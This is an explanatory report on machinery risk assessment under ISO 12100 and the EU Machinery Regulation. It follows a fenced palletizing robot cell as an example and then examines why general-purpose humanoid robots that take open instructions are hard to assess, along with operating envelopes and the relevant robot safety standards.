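# Risk assessment when a machine has no fixed intended use

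## How a machine's risks are assessed from its intended use

Before selling a machine such as a saw, a crane or an industrial robot, the manufacturer carries out a risk assessment to find out how the machine could injure people and what to change about it. The assessor first describes what the machine is for, who will use it, where, and for how long, and bases the later steps on that description. Humanoids and other general-purpose robots are hard to describe in this way because their makers sell them to carry out tasks that nobody has listed, usually on the user's instruction. Makers of general-purpose AI models, which can be used for many tasks and products, have a similar difficulty.

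ISO 12100, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization, sets out the procedure for designers worldwide. Annex III of the European Union's Machinery Regulation (Regulation (EU) 2023/1230) legally requires manufacturers who sell in the EU to follow nearly the same procedure. The Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, when it replaces the Machinery Directive of 2006.

### From limits to protective measures

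Annex III gives the manufacturer five things to do:

1. Determine the limits of the machine, including its intended use and any reasonably foreseeable misuse.
2. Identify the hazards the machine may create, and the situations in which they could hurt someone.
3. Estimate the risks, from how severe an injury could be and how probable it is.
4. Evaluate the risks, that is, decide whether they need reducing.
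5. Remove the hazards or reduce the risks with protective measures, in a fixed order of priority.

A protective measure can create a new hazard, so the manufacturer then repeats the process until no further risk reduction is required at step 4.

The limits are the stated uses, users, spaces and lifetime within which the assessment holds. ISO 12100 groups them into limits of use, space and time. Limits of use cover the machine's tasks and modes, and the training and abilities of the people around it. Limits of space cover how far the parts move and how much room people need. Limits of time cover how long the machine and the parts that wear out should last.

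The Regulation defines a hazard as "a potential source of injury or damage to health". A blade is a hazard even when it is locked in a cabinet away from people, and the assessor has to identify when someone will open the cabinet. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), a draft revision of ISO 12100, calls this a hazardous situation, which it defines as a circumstance that exposes a person to at least one hazard. Many hazardous situations arise outside normal operation, so the assessor also looks for them during transport, assembly, cleaning, repair and scrapping.

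Risk combines the probability of an injury with its severity. ISO 12100 breaks the probability down into how often and how long people are near the hazard, how likely the dangerous event is, and whether a person could still get out of the way. Neither text prescribes a formula. ISO leaves practical scoring methods to a separate technical report, and the evaluation in step 4 remains a judgement. The benchmark in the ISO draft is a risk reduction that at least meets legal requirements, given the current state of the art. Similarly, under the Regulation, a machine must come as close as possible to any requirement that nobody can yet meet in full.

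The assessment also determines which legal requirements the machine has to meet. Annex III lists many, including requirements on lighting, seats and static electricity. Most apply only if the hazard exists when people use the machine under the conditions its manufacturer foresaw, or in foreseeable abnormal situations, so a machine without a laser doesn't have to meet the laser requirements.

### Intended use and foreseeable misuse

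The European Union defines intended use as use "in accordance with the information provided in the instructions for use". This is circular, because it defines the instructions for use as the information the manufacturer gives the user about the machine's "intended and proper use" and the precautions to take. Intended use is therefore whatever the manufacturer writes down as the intended use. The definition does not refer to what the machine can physically do or what buyers do with it.

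If the assessment covered only the intended use, a manufacturer could forbid every dangerous action in the instructions and assess only what was left. The limits of the machine also include reasonably foreseeable misuse, which closes most of this gap. This is use that departs from the instructions but "may result from readily predictable human behaviour". ISO 12100 gives examples of such behaviour, such as reflexes when something goes wrong, lapses of attention, taking the easiest way to finish a task, and pressure to keep the machine running. Under Annex III, the manufacturer must also build the machine to prevent abnormal use that would create a risk, and forbidding that use in the manual does not fulfil this duty.

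The manufacturer chooses the intended use, and the assessor then considers how people doing that job with the machine are likely to depart from the instructions. The assessment does not cover uses that nobody could readily predict.

### The order of protective measures

In step 5 the manufacturer must consider measures in a set order rather than simply pick the cheapest. The manufacturer first tries to remove the hazard, or at least reduce the risk, through the design itself, for example with a rounded edge, a lower speed or a motor too weak to crush a hand. The manufacturer then addresses the remaining danger with guards, which are physical barriers, and protective devices, such as a light beam that stops the machine when someone crosses it. Information comes last, and includes warnings, training and advice on protective equipment.

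The order follows from what each kind of measure depends on. Removing a hazard protects everyone from it, however tired or careless they are. A guard protects people who are not thinking about it, but it can break, and workers sometimes remove guards that slow them down. A warning does not protect someone who has not read it or who ignores it when it matters. Emergency stops are not part of the ranking. Under the Regulation, they back up other safeguards and may not replace them.

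Some risk nearly always remains, and this is called residual risk. The Regulation requires that users be informed of the residual risks that remain despite the protective measures, but it does not define the term. The ISO draft defines it as the risk remaining after risk reduction, and distinguishes the risk left after the designer's measures from the risk left after the user has also acted, for instance by training staff.

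### A fenced robot arm that stacks boxes

For example, a warehouse might want a robot arm to stack boxes on pallets. The maker would supply the arm as partly completed machinery, the EU's term for an assembly that cannot perform a specific application by itself. An integrator, the firm that fits a robot to a particular application, would build the rest of the installation (the "cell") and assess its risks.

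The integrator starts by writing down the cell's limits. The cell takes closed cardboard boxes of up to 15 kg from one conveyor and stacks them to a height of 1.8 m. Trained warehouse workers start it, take away full pallets and clear stoppages, and technicians repair it. It stands indoors in a fenced area of 5 m by 4 m and should run two shifts a day for ten years. Given these limits, the integrator can leave the risks posed by children, rain and glass bottles out of the assessment.

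A pusher beside the conveyor, outside the fence, straightens each box before the arm takes it. At the end of its stroke, the pusher comes within a centimetre of the steel frame. Workers reach in there several times a shift, and the pusher could crush a hand. The integrator can design out this hazard, without needing a guard or sign, by shortening the stroke so that the gap always leaves room for a hand.

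The arm is more dangerous because it can kill. It moves fast under load, and a person caught between it and a full pallet could not escape. An arm slow and weak enough to be harmless could not keep up with the conveyor, so the integrator uses guards. The fence panels can be removed only with tools. The fence door has an interlock, a device that stops the arm when the door opens and keeps it from starting until the door closes. The arm takes a moment to stop, and a quick worker could reach it in that time, so the Regulation also requires a lock that holds the door shut until the danger has passed. The interlock is a safety function, meaning that it carries out a protective measure and its failure could raise the risk. Designers grade the reliability required of such a function on a scale of performance levels from a to e.

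Boxes can also fall. The gripper holds them by suction, and if the power failed in mid-swing, a 15 kg box could fly towards someone outside the fence. Annex III requires that a power failure not make a machine drop or throw what it is holding. The integrator therefore fits a vacuum reservoir and a valve that keep the grip until the arm has come to rest, and chooses fence panels strong enough to stop a box if a suction cup tears and lets go. A residual risk remains once the pallet has left the cell, because a badly packed stack may topple while a worker moves it. The integrator warns of this in the instructions and calls for safety shoes.

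The foreseeable misuse is climbing in to clear a jam. According to the instructions, a worker stops the cell, opens the door, frees the box and closes the door again. But a crooked box may jam just inside the opening where the conveyor passes through the fence, when the door is on the far side of the cell and a lorry is waiting. Sooner or later, someone in that situation will climb onto the conveyor and crawl through the opening, which has no interlock. The arm has stopped only because it has no box to pick, so it will move when the box comes free.

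A sign against climbing would be the last measure in the order, and a weak one here. The integrator first adds guide rails so that fewer boxes arrive crooked, since the Regulation requires manufacturers to take all necessary steps to prevent accidental blockages. A tunnel over the conveyor, too long and low to crawl through, blocks the route workers are tempted to take. For the jams that still happen, the integrator provides a hooked pole for freeing boxes from outside and moves the door next to the opening, so that the safe way in is also the shortest. The instructions and a sign at the opening explain how to use the pole and the door.

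The integrator repeats the steps with the fence in place and finds a hazard that the fence created. A colleague could shut the door while a worker is inside dealing with a jammed box, and the cell would restart. The integrator therefore changes the design so that closing the door only permits a restart, and someone must then press a button to start the cell. The button is outside the fence, out of reach from inside, and positioned to give a view of the whole floor. Because tall pallets would block part of that view, the integrator adds floor scanners that prevent a start while anyone is inside. The integrator repeats the steps once more and finds no risk that needs further reduction. The assessment holds as long as the cell stays within its limits.

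### Three layers of standards

In practice the integrator would have help from machinery standards, which come in three types. Type-A standards give concepts and principles for all machinery, and ISO 12100 is the main one. Type-B standards apply to many kinds of machine, and each covers one aspect of safety, such as the minimum gaps that avoid crushing parts of the body, or one kind of safeguard, such as interlocks. Type-C standards give detailed requirements for a particular machine or group of machines, and they take precedence where they differ from the more general standards.

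Type-C standards reduce the work each manufacturer has to do in a risk assessment. Machines under one type-C standard "have a similar intended use and present similar hazards", according to the UK Department for Business and Trade's *Notice of Publication 0139/26* (2026). A committee can therefore go through the hazards once for every maker of that kind of machine and agree on measures. Each manufacturer still carries out a risk assessment, but much of it consists of checking that the machine fits the standard's scope and then looking for anything unusual about it.

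A harmonised standard is one that a European standards body has drafted at the European Commission's request. Once the Commission has published the standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal, a manufacturer who follows the standard also gains a presumption of conformity, so the authorities start by assuming that the machine meets the legal requirements the standard covers. According to the Department for Business and Trade, a type-A standard alone does not give a full presumption. A type-B standard gives one only where a type-C standard or the manufacturer's own assessment shows that the type-B solution suits the machine.

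Many standards are relevant to the box-stacking cell. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2015* (2026) added new editions of several of them to the EU list in September 2026. These include two type-C standards, EN 415-4:2025 on machines that load and unload pallets and EN ISO 10218-2:2025 on industrial robot applications and cells, and the type-B standard on interlocks, EN ISO 14119:2025.

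A standard can be listed and still be incomplete. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2023/1586* (2023) lists a standard for forestry machines with a restriction, because the standard allowed a first access step of up to 700 mm, instead of 550 mm, on some wheeled machines, and the Commission judged that people could slip or fall. A manufacturer has to show conformity on the restricted points by other means.

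### The law and the edition in force

As of December 2026, the 2006 Directive still applies. A machine that reaches the EU market before 20 January 2027 must comply with it (Baker McKenzie, 2025). The move to the Regulation should not disrupt the procedure, since most of the Directive's requirements reappear there (IBF Solutions, *New Machinery Regulation*). Under a July 2026 amendment, the Commission must add requirements for high-risk AI systems to the Regulation by 2 August 2028 (EUROGIP, *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, 2026), but the amendment does not change the definitions or the five steps.

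The current edition of ISO 12100 dates from 2010, and ISO is working on a third draft of its successor after negative votes on the first two. The 2010 edition is on the EU's list of harmonised standards under the Directive, but that list lapses on the day the Regulation takes over. In October 2026 IBF Solutions reported that the Commission was preparing a first list under the Regulation, to be published by the end of the year, and expected it to carry over the vast majority of existing standards, some with restrictions. A month earlier Certifico (2026), an Italian technical publisher, had warned that the Regulation could start to apply with no type-A standard on its list. That would be a modest loss for a palletizer maker, because the presumption of conformity that matters most comes from the type-C standard.

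## Where the method depends on knowing the use

The integrator could assess the box-stacking cell because everyone knew what it would do all day, but the maker of a humanoid usually doesn't know how it will be used. In 2025 a study group at the engineering association IEEE drew on data about more than 160 humanoid models from over 120 companies. *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025) reports that the average model is 163 cm tall and weighs 66 kg, and that nearly all have a shell of metal alloy, carbon fibre or hard plastic.

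Suppose a company sells a two-legged humanoid of exactly that size for both warehouse and home work. Buyers tell it what to do in ordinary speech. A vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and spoken or written instructions into movements, controls its body. The company has not listed the robot's tasks, because it markets the robot as not limited to a fixed set of them.

### What each step takes from the use

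The first step is to set the machine's limits, which differ between the two settings. For a warehouse, the company could specify that the users are trained adults in safety shoes and that the space consists of level, well-lit aisles. In a home, the users are whoever lives there or visits, including toddlers and people too frail to step aside, and the floor has rugs, stairs and perhaps a sleeping dog. The machine's lifetime also depends on its use, because joints wear out faster from lifting heavy boxes for two shifts than from handling towels for an hour.

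To identify hazards, the assessor needs to know what the robot is holding and who is nearby. Some hazards come from the machine itself, since the humanoid can fall over and its elbows can pinch, whatever the task. Others come from the object it is holding, such as a kitchen knife or a pan of hot oil, and some also depend on the person. In *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*, Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026) give the example of an uncut blueberry, which a robot should not hand to a one-year-old. They also describe a robot that mixes bleach with ammonia when told to clean the kitchen. They consider it infeasible to list all such constraints. The integrator of the box-stacking cell had to think about only one kind of object, a closed cardboard box.

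Risk estimation also depends on knowing the use. Universal Robots' *Beyond human imitation* gives the example of a walking robot of 30 kg or more falling over. People are often close to it, and someone with their back to it can't avoid the impact. The severity depends on the setting. It may be low where people wear protective footwear and there are no children or stairs, and the function that prevents falls then needs at least performance level c. In more complex settings the severity counts as high, and the function needs level e, the highest. The 66 kg humanoid could therefore need level c in a well-run warehouse and level e in a home, even with the same legs and software. Universal Robots makes robot arms and has a commercial interest in humanoids looking hard to certify, but any assessor who used the same scoring would also set a stricter requirement for the home.

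Assessors can often rely on a type-C standard to evaluate the risks of an ordinary machine. Warehouse work and home help have too little in common for one such standard to cover a machine that does both.

The choice of protective measures depends on the use too. A fence suits a warehouse but is useless in a kitchen. A machine that walks slowly enough to be safe around a toddler may be too slow for a warehouse to pay for. The company also can't write a useful warning about a task it hasn't thought of.

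### How the main risks change between nine uses

The IEEE study group compared nine uses of humanoids and named the main risks of each.

| Use | Main risks | Study group's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Warehousing | Collisions in crowded aisles; load handling | Mostly manageable under existing standards |
| Manufacturing support | Injury near tools; unreliable precision work; effects on skilled workers | Significant barriers, with fine motor control a major limit |
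| Facility maintenance | Unreliable handovers of tools; unstructured spaces | Generally moderate |
| Customer service and reception | Too much trust in the robot; privacy | Physical risk modest, psychological and ethical risk raised |
| Security in public places | Injury in crowds; surveillance; hacking | Among the highest barriers |
| Outdoor delivery | Road traffic; difficult terrain; hacking | The most severe combination |
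| General home assistance | Privacy and hacking; overreliance; cluttered rooms | Moderate, but several risks at once |
| Support for elderly and disabled people | Injury in close care; emotional dependence; privacy; poor fit to the person's needs | Among the highest stakes |
| Childcare and education | Psychological and ethical harm; privacy; unpredictable behaviour | Physical safety non-negotiable |

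These are expert judgements, without scores or accident figures, but they show that the main risks differ greatly between uses. In the warehouse, the group's main concerns are collisions and loads, while in the home they are privacy and overreliance. Privacy is among the main risks in five of the nine uses, but the machinery procedure would leave it out because a loss of privacy is not an injury.

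The entry for home assistance oddly does not mention falls, although Prather and Keller warn elsewhere in their report that a humanoid of over 60 kg could collapse and trap a toddler, a pet or an elderly person. The group treats childcare and support for elderly people as separate uses, but many homes contain both a child and a grandparent. A robot that wipes the table, helps the grandfather out of his chair and hands the child a cup has gone through three of the nine uses in ten minutes, without anyone changing a setting or buying anything new.

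### Four kinds of open use

People call many machines flexible or general-purpose, and some of them cause the assessor no special trouble.

An ordinary industrial arm can be reprogrammed to weld car doors one year and pack chocolates the next. Its maker doesn't know the application, but whoever programs the arm does, before it starts to move. Every step of the assessment therefore still works. The only open question is who should repeat the steps for each new application.

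A maker might instead sell a humanoid for several listed tasks, such as unloading crates, wiping shelves and packing food. The assessment takes longer, but every step can still be completed. Most of the extra work is in identifying hazards, because the assessor must check each change from one task to another as well as the tasks themselves. For example, a robot that wipes shelves with solvent and then packs food may carry solvent over on its hands. Three tasks allow six such changes, counting each direction separately, and twenty tasks allow 380.

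When a machine takes open instructions, there is no task until a user speaks. The company therefore cannot complete the first step of the assessment, which is to state the limits of use. Without those limits, the assessor doesn't know which objects to examine for hazards and has no basis for estimating how often anyone will be exposed to those hazards.

A machine that keeps learning after sale may perform the same task for its whole life and still change how it behaves. The company can state the limits and identify the hazards as usual. But the evaluation fails, because the assessor's conclusion that no risk needed further reduction was based on how the machine behaved at the time.

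A risk assessment can remain valid even when the machine learns. ISO describes a laser cutting machine that pushes finished parts out of a metal sheet with 180 pins and suction cups. When the first attempt fails and a later one works, the machine records the difference, and other machines of the same type learn from it. Guards keep people away from the cutting table, so the learning adds no hazard.

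Open instructions and learning can also occur together. *Humanoid home robots are on the market* (Sandoval, 2026) describes Neo, a 30 kg home humanoid made by 1X that costs US$20,000. 1X promises that Neo will automate common household chores. For tricky tasks, an employee with a virtual reality headset takes over remotely, and the company records this for future learning. Neo takes open instructions from its first day. If 1X retrains the model on recordings from customers' homes and sends out the updated model, the robot also learns after sale, and both the limits and the evaluation fail.

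### Joined together "for a specific application"

A robot without a task list also fits awkwardly into the legal definition of a machine. The European Union's Machinery Regulation defines machinery as linked parts, at least one of which moves, "joined together for a specific application". The definition also covers an assembly that lacks only the software for "the specific application foreseen by the manufacturer". The regulation's list of definitions does not include "application".

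If an application is a single task such as stacking boxes, the 66 kg humanoid is not machinery, because its maker built it for no particular task. It would not be partly completed machinery either, because the only purpose of such an assembly is to become part of a machine or other equipment, and a buyer can unpack the humanoid and have it carry a box without building it into anything. A court would probably reject this reading, because it would leave the most versatile robots outside the Regulation, which under its first article should protect consumers and professional users in particular.

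The clause on missing software fits a maker who delivers a robot's body first and releases a planned program for unloading pallets later. The body would count as machinery from the start. But a customer who tells the humanoid to fold laundry isn't uploading anything, because the robot already has all its software, and the maker may never have thought of laundry.

Under the remaining, broader reading, "moving and handling everyday objects indoors" is specific enough to meet the definition. This reading brings the humanoid under the Regulation and best suits the Regulation's purpose. However, the assessor can learn almost nothing from such a broad phrase about who is exposed or what the robot is holding. The company would meet the definition but would still have to determine the limits that Annex III requires.

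The intended use can also affect whether the Regulation applies. The Regulation excludes household appliances "intended for domestic use" insofar as the EU's rules on low-voltage or radio equipment cover them. The maker of a humanoid robot sold only for housework might try to claim this exclusion, but that would be much harder if it also offered the robot to warehouses.

The Regulation's strictest list (Part A of Annex I) is for categories of machinery that have a serious inherent potential risk and meet one of four further conditions. One condition is "a degree of uncertainty in the existing risk assessment methods" for new kinds of machinery or technology. The European Commission could use this condition to add general-purpose robots to the list, but it would first have to establish how serious the risk is. One of the criteria for that is how often and how long the intended use or foreseeable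 misuse exposes people to the hazard.

### Whether the existing method is enough

ISO defended the existing procedure in ISO/TR 22100-5, a short 2021 technical report on machine learning in machinery. The report concludes that the risks AI brings to machinery "can be completely addressed by the methodology" in ISO 12100 if the manufacturer states an intended use and limits of use ("predetermined boundaries") and assessors address the AI's risks on that basis.

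The report's main example is a driverless factory truck. The conventional version follows fixed routes, mostly separated from its surroundings. The AI version chooses its own routes and speeds, and drives through areas where people may be anywhere. Its maker no longer knows where it will go or who will be near it, and can only partly predict how fast the brakes will wear. The maker instead sets an outer boundary and a top speed, and assesses new risks such as sudden changes of direction and driving through gaps without enough clearance. In place of guards, the truck has sensors that slow, stop or reroute it near people. A maker can therefore assess a machine without knowing everything it will do, as long as the maker knows the boundaries.

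This argument holds for the truck, but only the truck's movements are not fixed in advance. The truck still has one job, and ISO identifies the same hazard for both versions, a collision with a bystander or an obstacle. For a humanoid that might be holding a knife or a kettle, the list of hazards would change from one instruction to the next. The report also excludes AI "designed to act beyond specified limits that can result in unpredictable effects", and AI in safety systems such as the sensors that detect people. It shows that the method works for machines whose makers can specify their limits, but not whether the maker of a humanoid can specify them.

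The IEEE study group is less satisfied with existing standards. Prather and Keller write that "simply extending current safety requirements will not be enough." Their main argument is that most robot standards are written for machines that are fixed in place or stand stably without effort, whereas a two-legged humanoid has to keep balancing. The standards are also written for closed-off industrial cells or highly structured service work, but humanoids will meet untrained people in places that nobody prepared for them. The group wants new standards for stability and for interaction with people, and a classification of all robots that includes their capabilities.

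These complaints are mostly about the detailed standards for robots rather than the general procedure of ISO 12100. The study group accepts that existing standards can deal with most warehouse risks, and it asks for insight "tailored to the specific application", which again requires someone to know the application. ISO and the group could both be right, because the five steps may be sound even though committees have not yet written the requirements that would make them practical for humanoids.

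Other critics doubt that general-purpose robots exist. Lemaignan, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Humanoids*, describe the abilities of humanoids as "narrow, brittle, and context-dependent". They find only a few real use cases and name Agility Robotics, whose robots handle bins, as one of the few companies with a specific one. If they are right, a maker could list the few tasks its robot does well, and the assessor would again have a list of tasks to work from. Makers of specialised robots, who have an obvious interest in the outcome, argue similarly. Universal Robots recommends machines whose form suits the task, and in Fortune the head of another such company calls humanoids the wrong tool for most industrial applications today. Scientific American's *Why Humanoid Robots Still Can’t Survive in the Real World* attributes the rarity of general-purpose robots to a lack of the physical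 intuition that people gain from experience.

Humanoid makers have larger ambitions. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, a sceptic, quotes the head of the humanoid company Figure on the prospect of "one humanoid robot with a general interface, serving millions of tasks". There is some evidence of progress. In *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), a vision-language-action model controlled the humanoid Apollo as it put unfamiliar objects into containers, working with containers and surface heights that were not in the model's training data. These demonstrations are qualitative, so they show that the robot can do these tasks but not how often it fails.

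The risk assessment depends less on how many tasks a robot does well than on how many it will attempt. A humanoid that can do four jobs but tries four hundred exposes people to the hazards of all four hundred, and is probably most dangerous in the ones it does badly. Narrow ability makes the assessment easier only if the maker also gets the robot to refuse every other task. Lemaignan and colleagues want safety judged for the whole application, including the task and the surroundings, rather than treating narrow ability as reassuring. They report that developers often move the same software between factories, schools and eldercare without systematic validation.

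All three positions leave open whether a maker can set limits that the humanoid will stay within and that are narrow enough to use in the later steps.

### The third draft of ISO 12100

The revision of ISO 12100 might have offered guidance on this, but the disputes that have delayed it are about other matters. The first draft went to a vote between December 2024 and March 2025 and failed at CEN, the European standards body that votes alongside ISO. The second draft failed at both ISO and CEN around the end of 2025.

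France set out its remaining objections in a slide presentation, *ISO 12100 Revision, Evolution, and Conflict with Regulation* (2026). The draft allowed weaker safeguards than EU law does for the moving parts that transmit power inside a machine. It also introduced the term "tolerable risk", which France feared manufacturers would take as permission to accept risks they could have reduced. CEN-CENELEC's *Revision of EN ISO 12100 ‘Safety of Machinery’ Reaches Critical Stage* reports that the European Trade Union Confederation also objects to the term, because the Regulation refers only to residual risk.

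According to Certifico's *ISO/DIS 12100.3* (2026), a twelve-week ballot on the third draft began on 20 July 2026. It should have closed in mid-October, but no result appears to be public as of early December. Another rejection is possible. France had said it would vote no again unless there was progress on both transmission parts and the disputed diagram on tolerable risk. IBF Solutions' *EN ISO 12100 is being revised* reports that the new draft meets the French demand on transmission parts but leaves the diagram unchanged.

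The third draft adds little on AI. Its scope now covers the "principal implications" of AI for machinery safety. The assessor must now also consider restrictions on the use of AI when setting the limits of use, and the AI's "self-evolving behaviour" when looking for hazards. Self-evolving behaviour is relevant to machines that learn after sale. None of the main changes ISO lists is about open instructions, and the draft still defines a machine as parts joined together "for a specific application".

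IBF Solutions calls the draft essentially an editorial revision. It refers users to ISO/TR 22100-5 for details on self-evolving behaviour, but that report excludes machines designed to act beyond their specified limits.

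## Setting limits when the tasks cannot be listed

ISO's defence of the existing method depends on the maker stating boundaries in advance. For the 66 kg humanoid, those boundaries can't be a full list of tasks, because the tasks come from whoever is speaking to it. The assessor can instead permit only a short list of tasks, exclude particular uses, classify the robot by what its body can do, or write an operating envelope, which limits conditions such as places, people, objects, speeds and forces.

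### What speaks for each kind of limit

With a short list of permitted tasks, the assessor can still follow the whole procedure, and the company can start with two or three tasks and add more as it assesses them. But buyers want a humanoid largely because it can do more than a few set jobs. A task that sounds specific may also give the assessor very little information. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) gives the example of a household that asks a robot to prepare the living room for visitors without moving the children's puzzle. The request does not specify most of the objects, any of the steps or when the job is done. The robot might carry cushions or lit candles. A permitted task is useful to the assessor only if it names the objects and the place, as in "carry closed boxes of up to 15 kg between marked shelves".

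Exclusions are quick to write and keep the robot general-purpose. They suit dangers that users already know about, such as an explosive atmosphere in a paint shop. However, they permit any use the author forgot to rule out, and a company that can't list its robot's tasks will also miss some that should be excluded.

An operating envelope rules out any condition the company has not allowed. The assessor doesn't need to know whether the robot is sorting, fetching or stacking if every object is a closed box under 15 kg, the floor is level and everyone nearby is a trained adult. An envelope helps less when the danger comes from the task itself. For example, a robot allowed to handle both bleach and ammonia could still mix them.

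Classification by capability starts from the robot's body, which the company knows before the first sale. Prather and Keller recommend a shared taxonomy that would show how a humanoid relates to other robots, what capabilities to expect of it and which standards apply. The taxonomy would also help establish what kind of humanoid a company is deploying, and at what level of risk. Mass, height and strength are the same in every building, so the assessor can use them to work out the worst case for falls and collisions, but not for whatever the robot is holding, because even a weak robot can spill a kettle of hot water.

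A draft guideline from China's industry ministry also calls for standard methods of grading what humanoids can do, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026). The ministry opened the draft for comment from 25 August to 23 September. If such grades measure skill, they can't serve as safety limits by themselves, because a more skilful robot may drop fewer things, but its owner may also trust it with more dangerous jobs.

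An envelope is the most promising of the four options for the 66 kg humanoid. The robot's capability would determine the worst case, and a few exclusions would apply within the envelope.

### How automated driving specifies an envelope

Developers of self-driving cars have a similar problem, because they can't list every journey a car will make. They specify an operational design domain, which the engineering body SAE International defines in its standard J3016 as the operating conditions a driving system is designed for. ISO 34503, a 2023 standard, sorts these conditions into three groups:

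- Scenery is whatever stays put. It includes the type of road, the number and width of lanes, the surface, junctions, bridges and tunnels, and temporary features such as roadworks.
- Environmental conditions include rain, snow, wind, fog, daylight or street lighting, and the quality of the data connection.
- Dynamic elements are whatever moves, which means other traffic, pedestrians and the car itself, including its speed.

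The developer fills in each attribute, with a number where possible, such as millimetres of rain per hour.

UN Regulation No. 157, on systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver steering, shows what a completed specification looks like. The road must be closed to pedestrians and cyclists, and a physical barrier must separate traffic in opposite directions. The first version allowed speeds of up to 60 km/h, and a later amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h. The driver must be in the seat with the belt fastened. The manufacturer declares the remaining conditions, such as the weather. When the car is about to leave these conditions, the system signals the driver to take over, and if the driver doesn't respond, it stops the car.

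This works partly because the car can measure most of the conditions and partly because others maintain them. Highway authorities keep pedestrians off motorways and repair the barriers, so the manufacturer doesn't have to.

### An envelope for the 66 kg humanoid

The company could write a similar specification for its humanoid, once for each setting. The figures below are only illustrations.

| Attribute | Warehouse | Home |
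|---|---|---|
| Floor | Level, dry concrete; no steps | Level floor; no stairs; nothing loose underfoot |
| People | Trained adults in safety shoes; no visitors | Residents and visitors of any age and state of health |
| Objects | Closed boxes and bins from the site's stock list | Household objects except knives, hot liquids, medicines and chemicals |
| Payload | Up to 15 kg | Up to 5 kg |
| Speed | 1.2 m/s, or 0.5 m/s within 2 m of a person | 0.5 m/s, or 0.25 m/s within 1 m of a person |
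| Lighting | At least 150 lux | At least 50 lux |

In the warehouse, the employer can maintain every condition. It controls the doors, trains the staff, orders the boxes and pays for the lighting. If a pallet leaks oil onto the floor, someone has the job of cleaning it up.

In the home, the entry for people is accurate but limits nothing, because it includes everyone. A narrower entry, such as "no children under three in the room", would work only if the robot could judge ages reliably or if parents kept toddlers out of the kitchen whenever the robot was working, which few parents would do for long.

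The entry for objects works as a limit only if the robot can recognise what the entry excludes. A mug of hot tea may look the same from outside as a mug of cold water, and someone may have poured drain cleaner into a lemonade bottle. "Household objects" is also too vague for the assessor to work out what else to examine.

The company can fill in the entry for the floor but can't enforce it. The robot may be able to recognise and avoid stairs, but it can't stop a child from leaving toy cars in the hall. *AnyUser* (2026) points out that a robot working in a home for a long time has to cope with changes in furniture layout, lighting and the arrangement of objects. A home that met the conditions when the robot arrived may not meet them later that day.

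The robot can measure payload, speed and light itself, so these limits are enforceable, but they prevent less harm than they seem to. A 5 kg payload limit allows the robot to pick up a newborn baby. The speed limit covers walking but not falling. If the humanoid tipped over like a rigid rod pivoting at its feet, its head would hit the floor at √(3gL), where g is the acceleration due to gravity and L is the robot's height. For a height of 1.63 m, this is about 6.9 m/s, almost fourteen times the 0.5 m/s limit. A robot that buckled at the knees would land more slowly, but still well above the limit. The lighting limit would stop the robot from fetching a glass of water at night, and if it stood still in a dark hallway, someone could walk into it.

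The home envelope therefore fails on who is nearby and what the robot is holding, the two attributes that matter most to the later steps.

### Where the standards draw their limits

Standards committees also have to decide which robots and conditions each standard covers, and for mobile robots they do this mainly by where the robots are used. The draft of ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, covers machines, including two-legged humanoids, that need active control to keep their balance and could become unstable without power. It applies only in an industrial environment, defined as "a workplace where the public is excluded or restricted from access".

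The draft then excludes some types of robot entirely, including those that people ride or wear, floor-cleaning robots, and robots whose speed and direction a human operator alone controls. It also excludes particular hazards, such as those of freezers, explosive or corrosive surroundings, special hygiene requirements, and dangerous loads such as acids and molten metal. A humanoid that stacks frozen food could therefore fall under the standard, but its maker would have to deal with the freezer's dangers separately.

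ISO 10218 covers industrial robots, which are mostly arms. Its first part covers the robot, and its second covers the application and the cell around it. ISO 13482 covers robots that serve people. The current edition, ISO's *Robots and robotic devices* (2014), covers personal care robots for users "irrespective of age or capability". It excludes industrial robots, toys, medical devices and anything that travels faster than 20 km/h. Its draft replacement, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), covers personal and professional service robots and has an annex with examples of the spaces where they work.

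One humanoid can therefore fall under different standards without any change to its body or software. It would come under ISO 25785-1 when carrying boxes in a warehouse closed to the public, but probably under ISO 13482 when carrying them through a shop full of customers. In the warehouse, a version on a wheeled base that stays upright without power would come under another draft, ISO 26058-1 (*Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots*), which excludes self-balancing robots. The committees have a good reason for using public access as the dividing line, because it separates workplaces, where an employer can choose and train everyone near the robot, from places where anyone may turn up.

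The company in the running example sells its humanoid for both homes and warehouses. The 2024 draft of ISO 13482 applies to robots with several intended uses if at least one is within its scope, so the home use would be enough for the standard to cover the robot. The company would still need ISO 25785-1 for warehouse work, because the new ISO 13482 isn't meant to cover industrial applications. ISO's draft *Robotics — Safety requirements* contains requirements common to service and industrial robots, but it excludes service robots that ISO 13482 covers, so it would not give the company one standard for both markets.

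Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026), which summarises a guide for Robot Magazine, advises buyers to decide where the robot will work, what it will do, and with whom before they talk to a manufacturer. Otherwise they may pick the wrong standard. This is sensible advice for a factory, but what a general-purpose robot will do remains an open question.

Neither of the new standards appears to have been published by early December 2026. In June, ISO 25785-1 was a committee draft, and ISO had begun consulting its members on it (stage 30.20). A draft at that stage normally still has at least one full ballot to go before publication. Work to adopt it as a European standard began on 9 January, according to DIN's *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability*. The new ISO 13482 is much further along. ISO registered it for formal approval on 24 July 2025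 (stage 50.00), but in September 2026 Le Fil Robotique reported that it was still awaiting publication and that ISO 25785-1 had no publication date. Until the EU lists standards like these, they can't give the maker of a walking humanoid the presumption of conformity that a palletizer maker gets from a type-C standard.

### The "defined task and movement space" rule

Annex III of the EU Machinery Regulation limits what some robots may do. If a machine works with some degree of autonomy and its behaviour or logic is at least partly "self-evolving", its control system must not cause it to perform actions "beyond its defined task and movement space".

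This requirement applies to the design of the control system, so a maker can't meet it with a line in the manual. The movement space is easier to define than the task, because the maker can specify certain aisles or rooms and the robot can compare its position with a map. If the task is defined as "household help", almost nothing the robot does will go beyond it, whereas "loading the dishwasher" would restrict the robot so much that it would no longer be general-purpose. The rule doesn't state how narrow the definition must be, so the maker must still derive that from the risk assessment.

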